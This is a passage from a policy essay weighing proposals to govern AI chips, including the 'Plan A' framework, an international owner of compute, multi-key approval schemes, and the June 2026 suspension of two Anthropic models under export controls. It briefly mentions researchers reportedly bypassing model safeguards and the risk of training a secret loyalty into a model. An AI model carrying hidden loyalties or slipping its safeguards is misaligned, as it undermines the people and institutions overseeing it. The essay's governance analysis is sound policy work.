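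The weak point in this argument is the word "permanent". Authoritarian governments have fallen because their armies changed sides, their economies failed or their leaders died without a strong successor. Controlling the supply of chips would not by itself prevent any of this, but controlling their use might, if AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose loyalty a ruler would otherwise need. A body that runs the most capable models would therefore pose a much greater danger than one that keeps a register of chips.

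In July 2026, Scott Alexander answered people who had accused Plan A of creating a global surveillance state. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, he compares the plan's chip rules to American rules for potentially addictive medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. The factories that make these drugs and the pharmacies that buy them register with the government and accept inspections, and the pharmacies also have to prove that their stocks are secure. The rules irritate doctors and patients and sometimes contribute to shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14, and few people would call the system a dictatorship. Alexander thinks chips would be easier to regulate because fewer and larger companies make them.

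He guesses that Plan A would raise chip prices by a few per cent. His rough guess is that it would also make the AI chip industry's regulations more annoying than those of about 95% of American industries, when they are now about average. His first estimate was 75%, which he raised after consulting a chip expert and an AI model.

The comparison is convincing for factories and data centres, but less so for users. Pharmacies have to enter each sale of a controlled medicine in a database that every doctor in the state can consult, so the medical system does keep records on individuals. But a prescription reveals much less than a year of conversations with an AI model. The agency that regulates Xanax also doesn't own the world's supply, and owning it wouldn't allow the agency to replace its staff. Alexander is defending a plan under which companies keep their chips, and his argument doesn't apply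 to an international owner.

Plan A would ban new open-weight models, which would concentrate power, and offset this by requiring developers to publish their algorithms so that other companies could catch up. He also concedes that a less idealistic government could adopt the ban without the requirement.

### Who settles a disagreement

Plan A describes in detail how the United States and China could watch and disable each other's chips, but says little about how they would decide what to allow. The critic quotes one of the plan's examples, set in 2031, in which a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while people use it. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The US president calls Xi Jinping, they bargain, threaten and yell at each other, and Xi eventually agrees to a ban that binds both countries. More generally, the plan predicts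 that governments will ban whatever most nations consider unsafe, with each nation's view weighted by its bargaining power.

The critic objects that agreements normally exist to replace this kind of contest. The World Trade Organization's dispute procedure, for example, is meant to let a weaker country win a case it would lose in a contest of power. Without such a procedure, two governments that could wreck each other's economies would have to improvise in every crisis. The critic suspects that the procedure is missing because any rule that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing. Neither government would want to give other countries the deciding vote.

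One author replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal. The author argued that even without formal rules, open research and mutual vulnerability would be a significant improvement on the present. That may be true, but a government deciding whether to sign would want to know how often it could expect to lose. The lack of formal rules would be a bigger problem for an international owner, because regulators can leave many decisions to companies, while an owner that runs its own chips has to decide every day what to run.

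*Our Response to Seb Krier on Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, answers Krier's charge that the project's plan is central planning. It argues that the plan should be compared with an unregulated race, which the project expects to leave a few AI companies or the American government with enormous power. The president can already use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to take over a company's work, or use export controls to cut off its income. The response argues that network taps would spread power, because foreign governments and the public would see what only the American government can see now. Alexander reports the project's forecast that in 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter as much compute as the leader.

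This is a strong reply to anyone who assumes that power will stay dispersed if governments do nothing, but it doesn't show that governments would carry out the plan as written. A participant in the same online discussion argued that for every plan to spread power, there is a nearly identical plan that gives more power to those in charge, and that they would always prefer that version. China, for instance, might refuse Plan A with its privacy rules and hold out for the same deal without them. A defender of the plan answered that concentration of power is a matter of degree, and that a group of governments including real democracies is far less dangerous than a single dictator. The AI Futures Project says in *Additional Research for Plan A* that it is especially uncertain about how the United States would govern itself under the plan.

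Some of this dispute depends on what people expect from AI. Zvi argues that anyone who doubts superintelligence is coming soon should reject Plan A, since it requires real sacrifices to prevent something they don't expect.

### Eighteen days in June 2026

The American government showed in June 2026 that it can restrict access to AI models without owning any chips. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to provide its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone, and did so that night.

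*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes a scramble of about 24 hours before the letter. Amazon's researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic called the problem narrow, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The note describes the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

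The legal basis for the controls was uncertain. Export rules normally cover goods or information that a foreigner receives, but someone who types a question into a model on an American server never receives the model. An Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers. On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and that access would start to return the next day (quoted in Willison, 2026).

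The government may have had a good technical reason for the June order, but it also had a political quarrel with Anthropic. In March, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it sought limits on how its models could be used. Rasser takes no position on whether the order was retaliation, but objects that outsiders could not tell, because the United States had no trusted process for checking such a technical claim and choosing a proportionate response.

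This episode supports the AI Futures Project's claim that governments already have great power over AI, but it also shows limits on that power. Anthropic's older models stayed online, and its competitors kept selling theirs. Anthropic could publicly dispute the government's reasons, and a customer could go to court. A body that owned all the chips could have stopped the competitors' models as well, and the companies renting from it might have hesitated to criticise their only supplier. Rasser wants Congress to create a review agency with emergency powers and protection against capture by industry. That would be a sensible check on a regulator, but a regulator, unlike this body, would not own the chips.

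### Safeguards against the owner

Sastry and colleagues recommend limits for anyone who regulates compute, and Plan A adds others. Most of them assume that companies own the chips, and they would work differently if an international body held title:

| Safeguard | If companies own the chips | If the international body holds title |
|---|---|---|
| Split authority | Companies run the chips and the body inspects them | Works only if companies keep possession and secure rights of use |
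| Approval by several governments | No government can act alone | Still works if each government holds its own key |
| Narrow chip thresholds | Ordinary computers stay unregulated | Still protects ordinary computers, but not users of the best models |
| Judicial review | Companies can defend their property and licences | Requires a court that the body can't ignore |
| Compute for smaller states | States or their companies own some chips | Weak if the body can take the share back |

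Authority is easiest to split when the owner, the operator and the inspector are different organisations, since each can expose abuses by the others. An international owner could keep these roles separate by leasing chips back to companies for long periods and ending a lease only for specified breaches. Euratom gave the holders of its nuclear material an unlimited right to use it, which made its ownership harmless but left it with almost no power as owner. An owner of the world's chips would face the same trade-off, because stronger rights for the companies leasing them would leave it with fewer powers beyond those of a regulator.

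Privacy technology also depends on keeping inspectors separate from the operator. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* proposes a design in which inspectors receive only coded fingerprints of customers' data. This protects customers from the inspectors but not from the operator, who has the original data. An international body that ran the data centres would be the operator, so the design would not protect customers from it.

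A requirement that several governments approve large training runs would better survive a transfer of title, because a chip can require digital signatures that its owner doesn't have. Suppose five governments each hold a key and a large training run needs three of them. Two governments together could neither start a run nor block one. If a run needed all five keys, any single government could block it and demand favours in return for approval. The body that owns the chips should also need several keys to run large jobs of its own, read a user's data or cut a user off, since a lock on training alone would leave it free to spy on users or punish them. The keys would not help if enough of the governments colluded. The body would also have to be prevented from ordering chips without the lock, so the manufacturers and their inspectors would have to answer to someone else.

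One benefit of narrow thresholds is that they would keep the body out of most people's computers. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips were about one in 400,000 chips made in 2022, and they recommend leaving consumer hardware alone. But the number of chips is a poor measure of power. If the best models ran only on that fraction, its owner could still monitor and ration the most important uses of AI. The thresholds would also have to fall as algorithms improved.

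Suing an international body that owned the chips would raise two new difficulties. Its users would be tenants with only the rights in their leases, whereas a company whose chips a government seizes can sue for its property. International organisations are also usually immune from lawsuits in national courts, so the body's founding treaty would have to create a court open to companies and individuals as well as governments. The European Union has such a court, which can hear cases against Euratom, but national governments enforce its judgments. A court with no control over the data centres could order the body to restore a user's access but would have to wait for the body to comply. Legal action can also be much slower than a shutdown. In June 2026, Anthropic's models went offline within hours, and the first lawsuit came 11 days later.

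Courts also need evidence, and Plan A would supply a lot of it. Its preferred option, "total research transparency", would publish nearly all the code and experiments from frontier AI research, which would make it much harder to train a secret loyalty into a model. Most of the training data would stay private, though, and outsiders could examine it only through AI systems. Openness would also help hidden projects. The AI Futures Project estimates that about 67% of algorithmic advances would leak under this option, compared with 14% if researchers worked in sealed sites. It accepts the leaks because it worries more about bad regulation than about hidden projects. An international owner could publish its research too, but it would have a strong security argument for keeping it secret. One participant in the discussion of *AI 2040* warned that under secrecy, the American and Chinese governments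 might both learn of an extremely efficient algorithm and each run it without telling the other.

Smaller states would depend less on the owner if they had their own compute, but they would be starting with little. According to *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), the six G7 members other than the United States together had 79,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025, compared with 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States. These counts probably cover only part of the world's stock, but by these figures the six would have to more than triple their compute to reach a quarter of the American total.

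A small country that leased computing time from the international body would have it only for as long as the body approved. To resist the body, the country would need chips on its own territory that nobody could switch off from abroad. But it could also use those chips to break the agreement, and the body would have no quick way to stop it.
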